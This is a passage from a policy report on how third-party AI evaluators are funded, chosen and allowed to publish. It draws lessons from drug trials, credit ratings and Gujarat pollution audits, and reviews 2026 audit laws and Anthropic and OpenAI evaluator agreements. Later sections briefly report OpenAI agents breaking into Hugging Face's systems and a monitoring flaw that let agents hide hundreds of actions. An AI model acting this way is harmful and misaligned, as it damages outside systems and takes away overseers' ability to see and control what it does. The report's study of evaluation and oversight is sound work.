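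| Anthropic, to the consulting firm Accenture | – | Anthropic and Accenture | Depends on their contract |
| OpenAI, through its Safety Fellowship and Economic Research Exchange | – | Researchers whom OpenAI accepts | Depends on the terms of each award |

General support lets a group choose what to study, while other grants set the subject in advance. In March 2026, for example, Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres. Donors can also set up a whole line of research. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), a group of philanthropists provided about $38 million for METR and the research organisation RAND to develop tests for dangerous abilities in AI systems, including about $17 million for METR.

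CNBC compares the $71 million committed to METR with the $13.6 million it received in contributions in 2024. Donors may pay the $71 million over several years, so METR's annual income may have grown much less than these figures suggest. Much of METR's work also concerns models before release or AI agents that companies use internally, rather than the products customers use.

METR says it takes no payment from AI companies, and its donation page, *Why donate?*, also rules out gifts from employees of the companies that build the most advanced models. But it still needs those companies' cooperation. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports METR's disclosure that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. METR also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some people on the project in question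 had close personal relationships with such staff.

A company can influence an evaluator without paying it. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR says the companies had no editorial control, but they could decide which of their non-public evidence appeared in the public version, so they could keep readers from seeing some of the evidence for a conclusion. The team that tested ChatGPT Health avoided this problem by studying a product already on sale.

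Commercial evaluators need paying customers. Vals AI, which builds benchmarks for industry-specific tasks, has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year. A bank choosing an AI product has good reason to pay for an accurate score, but the product's developer would prefer a high one. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in a CNBC interview whether an auditor that publishes an unfavourable report will lose its customers.

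Accenture has more to lose than most evaluators. Anthropic pays it to provide embedded evaluators, and according to NPR, Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. A harsh evaluation could put both arrangements at risk. Anthropic has acknowledged part of this problem, saying that in the long term, funding for evaluators should come from pooled or government sources.

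### Drug trials and credit ratings

Medicine has the most evidence on how sponsorship affects results. In a review for Cochrane, a network that summarises medical research, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) combined papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with studies that had other funding. The company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (plausible range 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to have a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies had favourable results and half had favourable conclusions, the figures for sponsored studies would be about 64% and 67%.

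The usual checks of a trial's method, such as whether it assigned patients at random, did not explain the difference. A company can run a careful trial and still get the result it wants by comparing its drug with too low a dose of a rival's. It can also leave disappointing trials unpublished. Some of the difference may have an innocent cause, because companies may mostly sponsor trials of drugs they already have good reason to think will work. The review couldn't separate these explanations.

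An AI company could choose its comparison in the same way. It might hire excellent evaluators to test its medical chatbot on obvious emergencies and leave out the subtle ones. Every number in the report would be correct, but a hospital reading it would still overestimate the product's safety.

The company-pays model failed on a much larger scale in credit rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled risky home loans into securities and paid agencies to rate them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how a bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on the ratings, which collapsed along with the housing market.

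Bad ratings alone don't prove that the fees were to blame, since the agencies might have honestly misjudged the housing market. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies that bear on this. One found that an agency's team for monitoring existing securities judged them more accurately than its more business-oriented team for issuing ratings, and that the size of the difference predicted later downgrades. The other compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake.

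In 2008 New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to agree to charge up front. An agency that has already been paid has less reason to inflate the rating, but it still wants the client to come back. To remove that motive too, someone other than the client would have to choose the agency.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested such a change in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state's High Court has required heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure what came out of the chimneys and drains.

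The court had included safeguards. Auditors needed scientific qualifications and had to be recertified every two years, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify an auditor who filed false reports. It could also close a factory that filed no report, or cut off its water and electricity.

These rules did not produce honest audits. Factories said they could buy a report for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), and those that reported a payment had spent about 24,000 on average. An honest audit of a textile factory, the most common type of factory in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors couldn't have taken all the measurements they reported. The regulator knew the reports were unreliable and barely looked at them.

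The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system and left the others as they were. Under the new system:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
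- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at some of the factories that still hired their own auditors, so the researchers could compare the two groups. The table shows the results for airborne dust, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and for all pollutants together.

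| | Factory hired its auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat dust readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| How much more often auditors than checkers found readings within the limit, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

Auditors hired by the factories reported that 93% of factories met the dust limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. The auditors seem to have favoured figures just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, because these would attract little attention. The new system removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance.

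Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when they worked under the new rules. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the new system attracted more honest firms. The firms evidently knew how to measure pollution accurately and did so when the incentives changed.

Factories in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) A few extremely dirty factories account for part of this result. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11, although they had evidence that those readings were genuine. Water pollution fell more than air pollution, for which the change was small and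 could have been due to chance.

Nearly all the improvement occurred at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator's penalties explain this well. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity more than 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time for readings up to one and a half times the limit. Honest reports therefore had the most effect on factories that expected severe punishment.

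### What the experiment did not separate

Random assignment, payment from the pool and repeat checks all started together at each factory in the new system, so nobody can say how much of the effect came from changing who paid the auditor. The fee also nearly doubled, and some auditors may have become more careful because they now had well-paid work to lose.

The evidence on the bonus, which started a year later, is weaker. Reported pollution in the new system had fallen over the previous year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. That fits the idea that auditors became more accurate to earn more. But every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so the estimate depends on assumptions about how reports would have changed without the bonus.

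Duflo and colleagues argue that paying auditors from a central pool, having someone other than the factory choose them, and rechecking their measurements work best together. If the pool pays the auditor but the factory still chooses him, he has a reason to be lenient. If someone else chooses him, he may still take a bribe from the factory unless he fears that a checker will repeat his measurements. This reasoning about incentives is convincing, but the experiment did not test it.

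The factories also didn't pay into the pool. The researchers raised the money, so the experiment doesn't show how companies behave when they have to pay for their own audits. Auditors still arranged their visits in advance, which gave factories a chance to run cleaner for a day. The study followed the new system for only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warned that checkers might start colluding with auditors over a longer period.

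The state adopted much of the scheme, though slowly. 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research, reports that the regulator's leaders approved random assignment, a fixed fee and rechecks in 2012, and that the changes took effect in January 2015. J-PAL, a research network to which the four economists belong, also dates the new rules on random assignment to 2015 in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

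Repeat checks would be easy to apply to many AI studies. A second team could send a random fifth of the original questions to the same version of a chatbot, several times each, and have other physicians grade the answers without seeing the first grades. This would expose invented results or lenient grading. The team would also need to write some questions of its own, because repeating the original ones wouldn't show whether the evaluator had asked only easy questions.

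Random assignment would be harder in AI than in Gujarat, where dozens of firms could make the same standard measurements. Andrew Freedman of the policy group Fathom told NPR that the whole field in AI consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. A specialist in biological weapons can't simply replace one in medical advice, and many of the qualified people have worked at AI companies or have friends there. For some subjects, a fair draw might include only two or three candidates.

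### Two bodies that take industry money

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), an American research organisation, studies how air pollution affects health. The EPA and the motor vehicle industry have jointly funded it since 1980. One committee oversees the research and another reviews the results. Kalkar and colleagues stress that both committees work independently of the sponsors and of each other.

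In the 1990s, two large American studies linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths. Industry groups challenged the findings and demanded the underlying data, which contained confidential information about participants. HEI arranged for a new team to reanalyse the data, and in 2000 that team largely confirmed the original results. Car makers had helped pay for the reanalysis, and its findings supported stricter pollution rules. One case can't prove that the money never influences HEI, but an organisation controlled by its funders would have tried to avoid a result like this.

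HEI has an easier job than an AI evaluator in one respect. Its particle studies affect the whole car industry, so no manufacturer suffers much more than its competitors, but a study of ChatGPT Health singles out one company, which could threaten to stop contributing. This is a reason to make contributions compulsory.

American public companies and securities brokers must pay fees to fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees their auditors. Congress created the board in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, approves its budget. The board decides which firms may audit public companies, inspects samples of their work and can fine them.

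But each company still hires and pays its own auditor, and only the money for the PCAOB's oversight comes from a common source. Accounting therefore has the repeat checks used in Gujarat, but not the outside assignment of auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had testified in favour of forcing companies to change auditors regularly, but the 2002 law didn't require it. The PCAOB's public inspection reports also don't normally name the companies whose audits were faulty. An AI overseer on this model might raise the quality of evaluations, but customers wouldn't learn which products had been poorly evaluated.

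### A pooled fund for AI

In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues proposed that AI companies pay compulsory fees for evaluations and that an outside body assign the evaluators. An oversight body would decide which groups qualify as independent verification organisations (IVOs). A separately governed administrator would collect the fees into a fund in advance, choose an IVO for each evaluation and pay it. Larger or more complicated evaluations would cost more, and neither the companies nor the IVOs would have a say in running the fund.

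To get an assignment, an IVO would submit a plan for the evaluation. A committee would first reject plans that were technically inadequate or came from groups without the right expertise or security, and only then compare prices. If several IVOs qualified, the committee could rotate the work or hold a competition. The company could object to an IVO if it documented a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but it couldn't pick a replacement.

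The fund would pay the IVO in stages, as it finished collecting data, handed over its evidence and delivered its assessment. To be paid, the IVO would have to follow the approved plan and document any changes. It would earn nothing extra for a favourable result. It would also earn no bonus for finding more failures, because that might lead it to count trivial ones.

The plan also sets money aside for replication, retesting and investigating incidents, and neither the funders nor the original evaluators could veto that work. This is the plan's nearest equivalent to Gujarat's repeat checks. IVOs would get no direct bonus for accuracy, but one that did poor work could lose future assignments or its status. For many AI questions, this is more practical than Gujarat's bonus, which depended on comparing two measurements of the same chemical, because even careful experts may disagree, as two physicians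 might about how urgent a case is.

Even if fees were compulsory, a company could pay its share and then pass an evaluation by withholding records that might make it fail. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want the law to require companies to share relevant information, and to let an IVO report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion.

The proposal does less for publication. The company, the oversight body, regulators and courts would receive the full findings. A business that had built the product into its own system would get the findings relevant to its use. The public would see anonymous, combined results and a statement of assurance. A patient could therefore learn how medical chatbots perform in general, but perhaps not how often ChatGPT Health misses an emergency.

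Gujarat's audits were written for the factory and the regulator, which could shut the factory down, rather than for the public. An AI regulator with similar powers might be able to make companies improve their products without publication. If the regulator lacked those powers, a pooled fund could pay for excellent evaluations that few people read, unless the law also gave evaluators the right to publish.

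Several of the bodies in this plan, including the fund administrator, don't exist yet. Its four authors also work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote evaluation, and these might gain from a compulsory fund. That possible gain is a reason to look closely at how much work the plan would create for evaluators, but it doesn't weaken the argument against letting companies choose their evaluators, which rests on evidence from other industries.

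### The Meta election studies

Companies can offer researchers data and experiments on a scale that no donor can match. During the 2020 American election, Meta worked with outside academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected users' political views. Meta didn't pay the academics, but it covered the cost of the research, and its staff worked with users' raw data.

In one experiment, the team recruited more than 20,000 consenting users of each platform. For three months, some of them saw posts in chronological order instead of the order Meta's algorithm would have chosen. They spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes didn't measurably change. Outsiders with ordinary accounts couldn't have run this test, because they can't alter what thousands of other people see.

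The academics got better terms than most researchers who work with companies. The team registered its plans in advance. The academics had the final say over the papers' conclusions, although Meta could review the papers for breaches of privacy or other legal duties. The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in 2023.

Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project from the start. He judged the research trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and didn't think later projects should copy it. Meta had decided that the project would happen. Its employees also knew far more about its data than the academics did, and researchers can't ask for data they don't know exists. The publication terms were strong, but Meta had too much influence over the questions for the studies to be fully independent by the definition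 used here.

Bagchi and colleagues (2024) later criticised the experiment itself because Meta had taken emergency steps against misinformation around the election while the test was running. Users with the normal feed may therefore have seen less misinformation than usual, which would make the algorithm look better than it was in ordinary times. A company that supplies the product, the data and the staff can affect a result in this way without anyone intending it.

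Researchers can still accept such offers. Similar access to ChatGPT could help them learn whether people who get a warning about chest pain go to hospital sooner. To reduce the company's influence, outsiders could choose the questions after seeing a full list of what the company records, and the company could agree to log every change to the product during the test. A funder with no stake in the outcome could pay for a second team to repeat the analysis.

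There is also a case for making companies pay even when they bring no data. Kalkar and colleagues argue that AI companies, rather than the people who use their products, should pay for checking those products because the companies create the risks and earn the profits. Drug companies have paid part of the cost of the FDA's reviews of their products through fees since 1992, but they can't take an application to a more lenient US agency.

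### Donors and governments have interests too

Philanthropic money avoids the most obvious conflict, but donors decide which dangers get attention. METR plans to spend its newly pledged money on topics such as AI systems that act on their own, AI that speeds up its own development, and serious incidents. These are important, and some need expensive research. But the list in METR's announcement doesn't include medical advice or what happens to lonely people who talk to a chatbot every night.

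Kalkar and colleagues complain that plans for IVOs also centre on catastrophe and on the few companies that build the most advanced models. Two of them run a project on testing AI in everyday use, so they have a stake in this argument. But Silva's count is consistent with their complaint, since hardly any of the safety papers drew evidence from deployed systems. That doesn't show that donors caused the neglect, because researchers who worry about future catastrophe may choose to study it and seek donors who share their concern.

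A group can also come to depend on a single donor. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. General support leaves Epoch AI free to choose its projects, and there is no public evidence of interference. Still, any organisation that gets this much money from one donor has a reason to avoid disappointing that donor.

Governments can pay for research on subjects that interest neither companies nor donors. But a government may also want its country's AI industry to succeed, and ministers may not welcome a study that reflects badly on a major employer or on a system their own departments use. Elections can change what officials will fund. One developer described to Reuel and colleagues political pressure over research on bias, and a grant agency could face the same pressure. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that an oversight body outside government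 might be better protected from political changes, budget limits and caps on pay.

Since these funders have different interests, it helps if more than one of them pays for studies of the same product. A developer might prefer an evaluator to test only easy cases, and a donor might be most interested in rare disasters. If three teams, one paid by a hospital insurer, one by a government grant and one by a pooled fund, all found that a chatbot missed about half of emergencies, it would be hard to blame the result on the funding.

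## Do the audit laws and evaluator agreements of 2026 lead to published studies?

An evaluator with independent funding still needs access to an AI system and the right to publish what she finds. In 2026 several American states passed laws on outside evaluation, and Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let evaluators work inside their companies. Outside evaluators published several reports that year, and in some they disagreed with the companies. But these reports deal mostly with unreleased models and internal safeguards, and the new laws don't appear to have led to any published evaluations yet.

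### The audit laws

Kalkar and colleagues summarise the main American measures.

| Measure | Status | What evaluators assess | Who may evaluate | Must companies take part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026, with audits from 2028 | Catastrophic risks at large developers of the most advanced AI | Qualified, independent third parties | Yes, every year |
| California SB 813 | Passed in September 2026 | No required subject | IVOs that the state designates by 2028 | No |
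| California AB 1405 | Companion to SB 813 | No required subject | Auditors, who must register with the state by 2029 | No |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed in May 2026, as a pilot | AI systems, against risk standards set by the state | Up to five IVOs that the state selects | Unclear |
| Federal FRONTIER AI Act | Bill introduced in July 2026 | Whether large developers are reducing catastrophic risks | IVOs with a licence from the Department of Commerce | Yes, every six months |

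Illinois has the only state law that clearly requires companies to undergo an evaluation. Its auditors might examine whether a model could help someone build a weapon, but they probably wouldn't need to check how often it tells an asthma patient to wait before seeking care. The requirement also applies only to large developers, so a small company that sells a medical chatbot built on someone else's model would be exempt.

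Under SB 813, California will have a list of approved evaluators, but no company has to hire one. The list could still help a hospital that wants an evaluation but can't tell a competent evaluator from a bad one. OSHA has a similar list of recognised laboratories for electrical goods, but inspectors and shops also insist on seeing a laboratory's mark, and SB 813 creates no such demand for evaluations.

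Connecticut's pilot comes closest to covering everyday products, because its evaluators will assess AI systems in general rather than a few companies' catastrophic risks. How much it reveals will depend on which systems take part and what standards the state sets. Virginia has only let a state commission study whether IVOs would be useful, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence.

A licence shows who is qualified to evaluate, but it doesn't determine who picks the evaluator for a particular company. Gujarat's pollution auditors also had official certificates, yet they filed false reports for the factories that hired them. It is also unclear how much of these evaluations the public will see. If the reports go only to a regulator, patients and hospitals will be in the same position as doctors before 2007, who saw the selection of trial results that journals printed while the FDA held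 the complete results.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes how to comply. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the code calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. A company could argue that a week of ordinary API access is appropriate, while an evaluator might want to see how the company trained the model. They write that evaluators often get little time and limited access and information, which can make their work less rigorous. They propose a way to describe different levels of access, but it covers tests for dangerous abilities before release, so it wouldn't settle what outsiders may learn about a product already on sale.

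Europe's Digital Services Act does more for publication, because it requires very large platforms and search engines to pay for an outside audit every year and publish the report, although they may leave out confidential passages. OpenAI has to comply from January 2027 because of ChatGPT's search function. But each company picks its own auditor, who checks whether the company has met its legal duties. A reader might learn that OpenAI had properly assessed the risk of ChatGPT giving bad health information without learning how often it does.

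### The White House accord and the dispute over publication

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document lists four safety measures, including independent evaluation. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that it doesn't explain how companies should conduct the evaluations. A company can therefore satisfy the accord by choosing an evaluator who studies a narrow question and publishes little.

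On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for evaluators who could publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish.

The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second measure would reduce leaks, but because the field has only a few dozen organisations, it would also make people who can compare companies harder to find.

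Anthropic replied that this account didn't describe all of its negotiations. It said that evaluators who had worked with it before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had by then signed a letter from evaluators that asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

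This dispute is hard to settle because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, knowing how much computing power a company used to train a model may help competitors catch up, and may also help outsiders judge how quickly the company's models will improve.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October Anthropic announced three levels of access, which Reuters described as follows.

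| Tier | Known evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats | Enough for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | None named | More information | Needs no approval, but Anthropic can redact |
| Third | METR | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights afterwards. Starting new evaluators on a small project makes sense, but SecureBio therefore needs Anthropic's approval both to publish this review and to get the additional access and rights.

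In the third tier, six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories, which Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* says the company fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can complain publicly without revealing what was redacted. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague. METR keeps the team's work from its other researchers, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

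These terms give METR a real right to publish. However, its access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Excluding customer data protects users' privacy, but it probably also prevents METR from using customers' conversations to find out how often Claude gives them harmful advice.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish all the information about its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives evaluators deep access to its information and has them share evidence and conclusions about the risks. It also requires that evaluators own no shares in the company they evaluate and don't depend on it financially or operationally. METR appears to meet the financial part of this standard. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is also one of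 the evaluators, but Accenture's commercial dealings with Anthropic are harder to reconcile with the standard.

Clubic reports that Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, while admitting the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that regulators choose a bank's examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes many of the agreements' terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

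| Evaluator | Subject | Length | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, with six people | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour | Not stated | Findings, after redaction of confidential information |
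| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not stated | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence, but it can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if it confirms the information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring tool had stopped working for a month, Apollo would have to find the gap in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report only the refusal and how it limited the conclusions.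 The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, but it also gives the company some control over the evidence that employees are best placed to provide.

Critics focused on access because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that the evaluators had very narrow tasks, that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. Apollo must also tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any unapproved employee who approaches it, which may deter engineers from reporting problems privately.

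Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that in many cases OpenAI can also approve each member of an evaluation team. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators before the company fired him, wrote that OpenAI was quietly retreating from Altman's promise. Korbak may have a grievance, but OpenAI supports part of his complaint by conceding, in a footnote to its announcement, that METR's task is "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four projects examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

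OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said evaluators can ask to speak to more employees and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying it gives evaluators some of the same resources as its own researchers, including source code and training data. That is far more than customers see, but it isn't the access Altman promised.

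A narrow task doesn't necessarily lead to a worse public report. Readers could learn more about secretive models from an evaluator with four months and a right to explain redactions than from one with broader access if the company removed most of the latter's evidence. But none of the four projects is designed to study how ChatGPT treats its users. OpenAI says some of its other outside evaluators work mainly on models it has released or is about to release.

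### What evaluators have published so far

METR's recent reports show how much the terms can vary. METR worked with Redwood Research, another non-profit, on the reports about the Hugging Face attack and the monitoring system.

| Published in 2026 | Subject | What the company could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | Comment on it and redact non-public information |
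| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 before release | Review and edit the summary |
| 20 October | Part of Anthropic's August risk report | Veto publication or redact anything |
| 22 October | OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents | Redact sensitive information without readers being told |
| 5 November | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Redact non-public information, which METR could disclose |

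METR has been able to publish unwelcome conclusions. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of an earlier Anthropic risk report and wrote that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about the use of its model, and METR objected to the sample size, the wording and the coarse questions. METR also cited its own research showing that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately.

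A company may also have the power to block a study but never use that power. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic block it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its feedback. The study still wasn't independent by the definition used here, because Anthropic could have stopped it after reading the conclusions. The reviewers also relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, so they couldn't check its claims against other records.

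The November report had stronger publication terms, but more of its evidence was redacted. After an 11-week investigation, METR found that scores on a combined measure of ability had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and that the models responsible were unreleased. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and lists which important evidence they could and couldn't discuss.

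Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other companies "a roadmap" for speeding up, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. This is a good reason to hide a training technique, but readers can't tell how much of the redacted evidence it covers. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also removed the analysis of what might slow the acceleration down, so readers have to trust METR's judgment on whether the trend will continue.

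METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. McCandlish wrote that this work began well before the new programme for embedded evaluators and was separate from it. METR's embedded team appears not to have published its own report by late November.

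OpenAI had kept tighter control over an exercise that ran from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't checked the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators had also agreed not to disclose OpenAI's redactions, so readers couldn't tell whether the summary left out an important result. METR and Redwood said they expected more openness in future work.

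An evaluator may also soften a report even when the developer has no veto. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and OpenAI let METR and Redwood investigate. The evaluators had planned to spend two days at the company but needed six, and they received more complete records only on the last of three visits, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But Reuters reports that they admitted worrying about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this affected how they drafted and redacted the report. A stronger right to publish wouldn't remove that worry, because the evaluators would still need an invitation next time.

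Smaller edits can matter too. When METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had tested its gpt-oss model, OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to differences between a draft and the published paper. METR said its conclusions didn't change, but comparing the two versions could have shown readers how OpenAI had responded to a request for clearer safety thresholds.

The September report came closest to examining a product. METR (2026) had API access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days and tested it on five tasks, and the summary appeared on the day Anthropic released the model. The report was about how much the model might speed up AI research at Anthropic, so a hospital or a bank can learn little from it about how the model will behave with its customers.

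### Should evaluators concentrate on the leading companies?

This focus on unreleased models and internal research is partly deliberate. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the few companies that build the most advanced AI, including their security, decision-making and internal-only models. Product tests would miss damage that a model causes before anyone sells it, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents can cause such damage. Product tests would also miss the theft of a model or managers ignoring a safety rule.

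Audits under this plan would cover more than catastrophic risks. The four categories of risk are deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security and wider social effects, with examples including false medical information, addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm. An audit could therefore cover ChatGPT Health, but only as one part of a review of the whole company.

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, which they consider the best current practice, auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. They recommend the second level, which involves more access to internal information and a broader look at the company, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry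 out an audit at the third or fourth level.

Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to start from a particular use of a model. The same model might sort job applications in one office and draft emails in another, and perhaps only the first use needs an outside evaluation. With each finding, evaluators would specify the model version, the users, the connected software, the human supervision and anything they left out. A good result for a triage chatbot in one hospital wouldn't automatically apply to another hospital with different patients, or to the next version of the model.

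A popular model may have thousands of uses, which makes it hard to evaluate them all. Kalkar and colleagues propose that lawmakers set criteria for choosing which to evaluate, such as how severe and reversible the harm is, how vulnerable the affected people are, and whether an existing regulator can do the job. But hospitals and other businesses often lack the information about the underlying model needed for such an evaluation, because only its developer has it.

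Each approach finds faults that the other would miss. A fault in a model used by a thousand hospitals can reach all of them, and a single audit of the developer could find it. But examining the developer won't reveal that one hospital's instructions make the chatbot too reassuring. Mount Sinai's researchers measured ChatGPT Health's 52% failure rate in emergencies by testing the finished product, without access to OpenAI's offices.

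The competition for evaluators is also less severe than it first appears. Few people can search a training run for signs of deception, and METR and Apollo have good reasons to assign them to the most dangerous systems. Testing a triage chatbot mainly requires physicians and people who know how to design experiments, and they don't have to come from METR. Money and lawmakers' attention are harder to divide. The Illinois law already gives priority to catastrophic risk, and the FRONTIER AI Act would do the same nationally.

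Either approach would leave open how much the public gets to read. Brundage and colleagues would give full reports to boards, executives and sometimes regulators, and let companies and auditors publish summaries or redacted versions. Kalkar and colleagues would give the public mainly combined, anonymous results. Either plan could improve products, but a patient who wanted to know one chatbot's failure rate might still have to rely on a researcher who has no agreement with the company.

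### Would buyers ask for outside studies?

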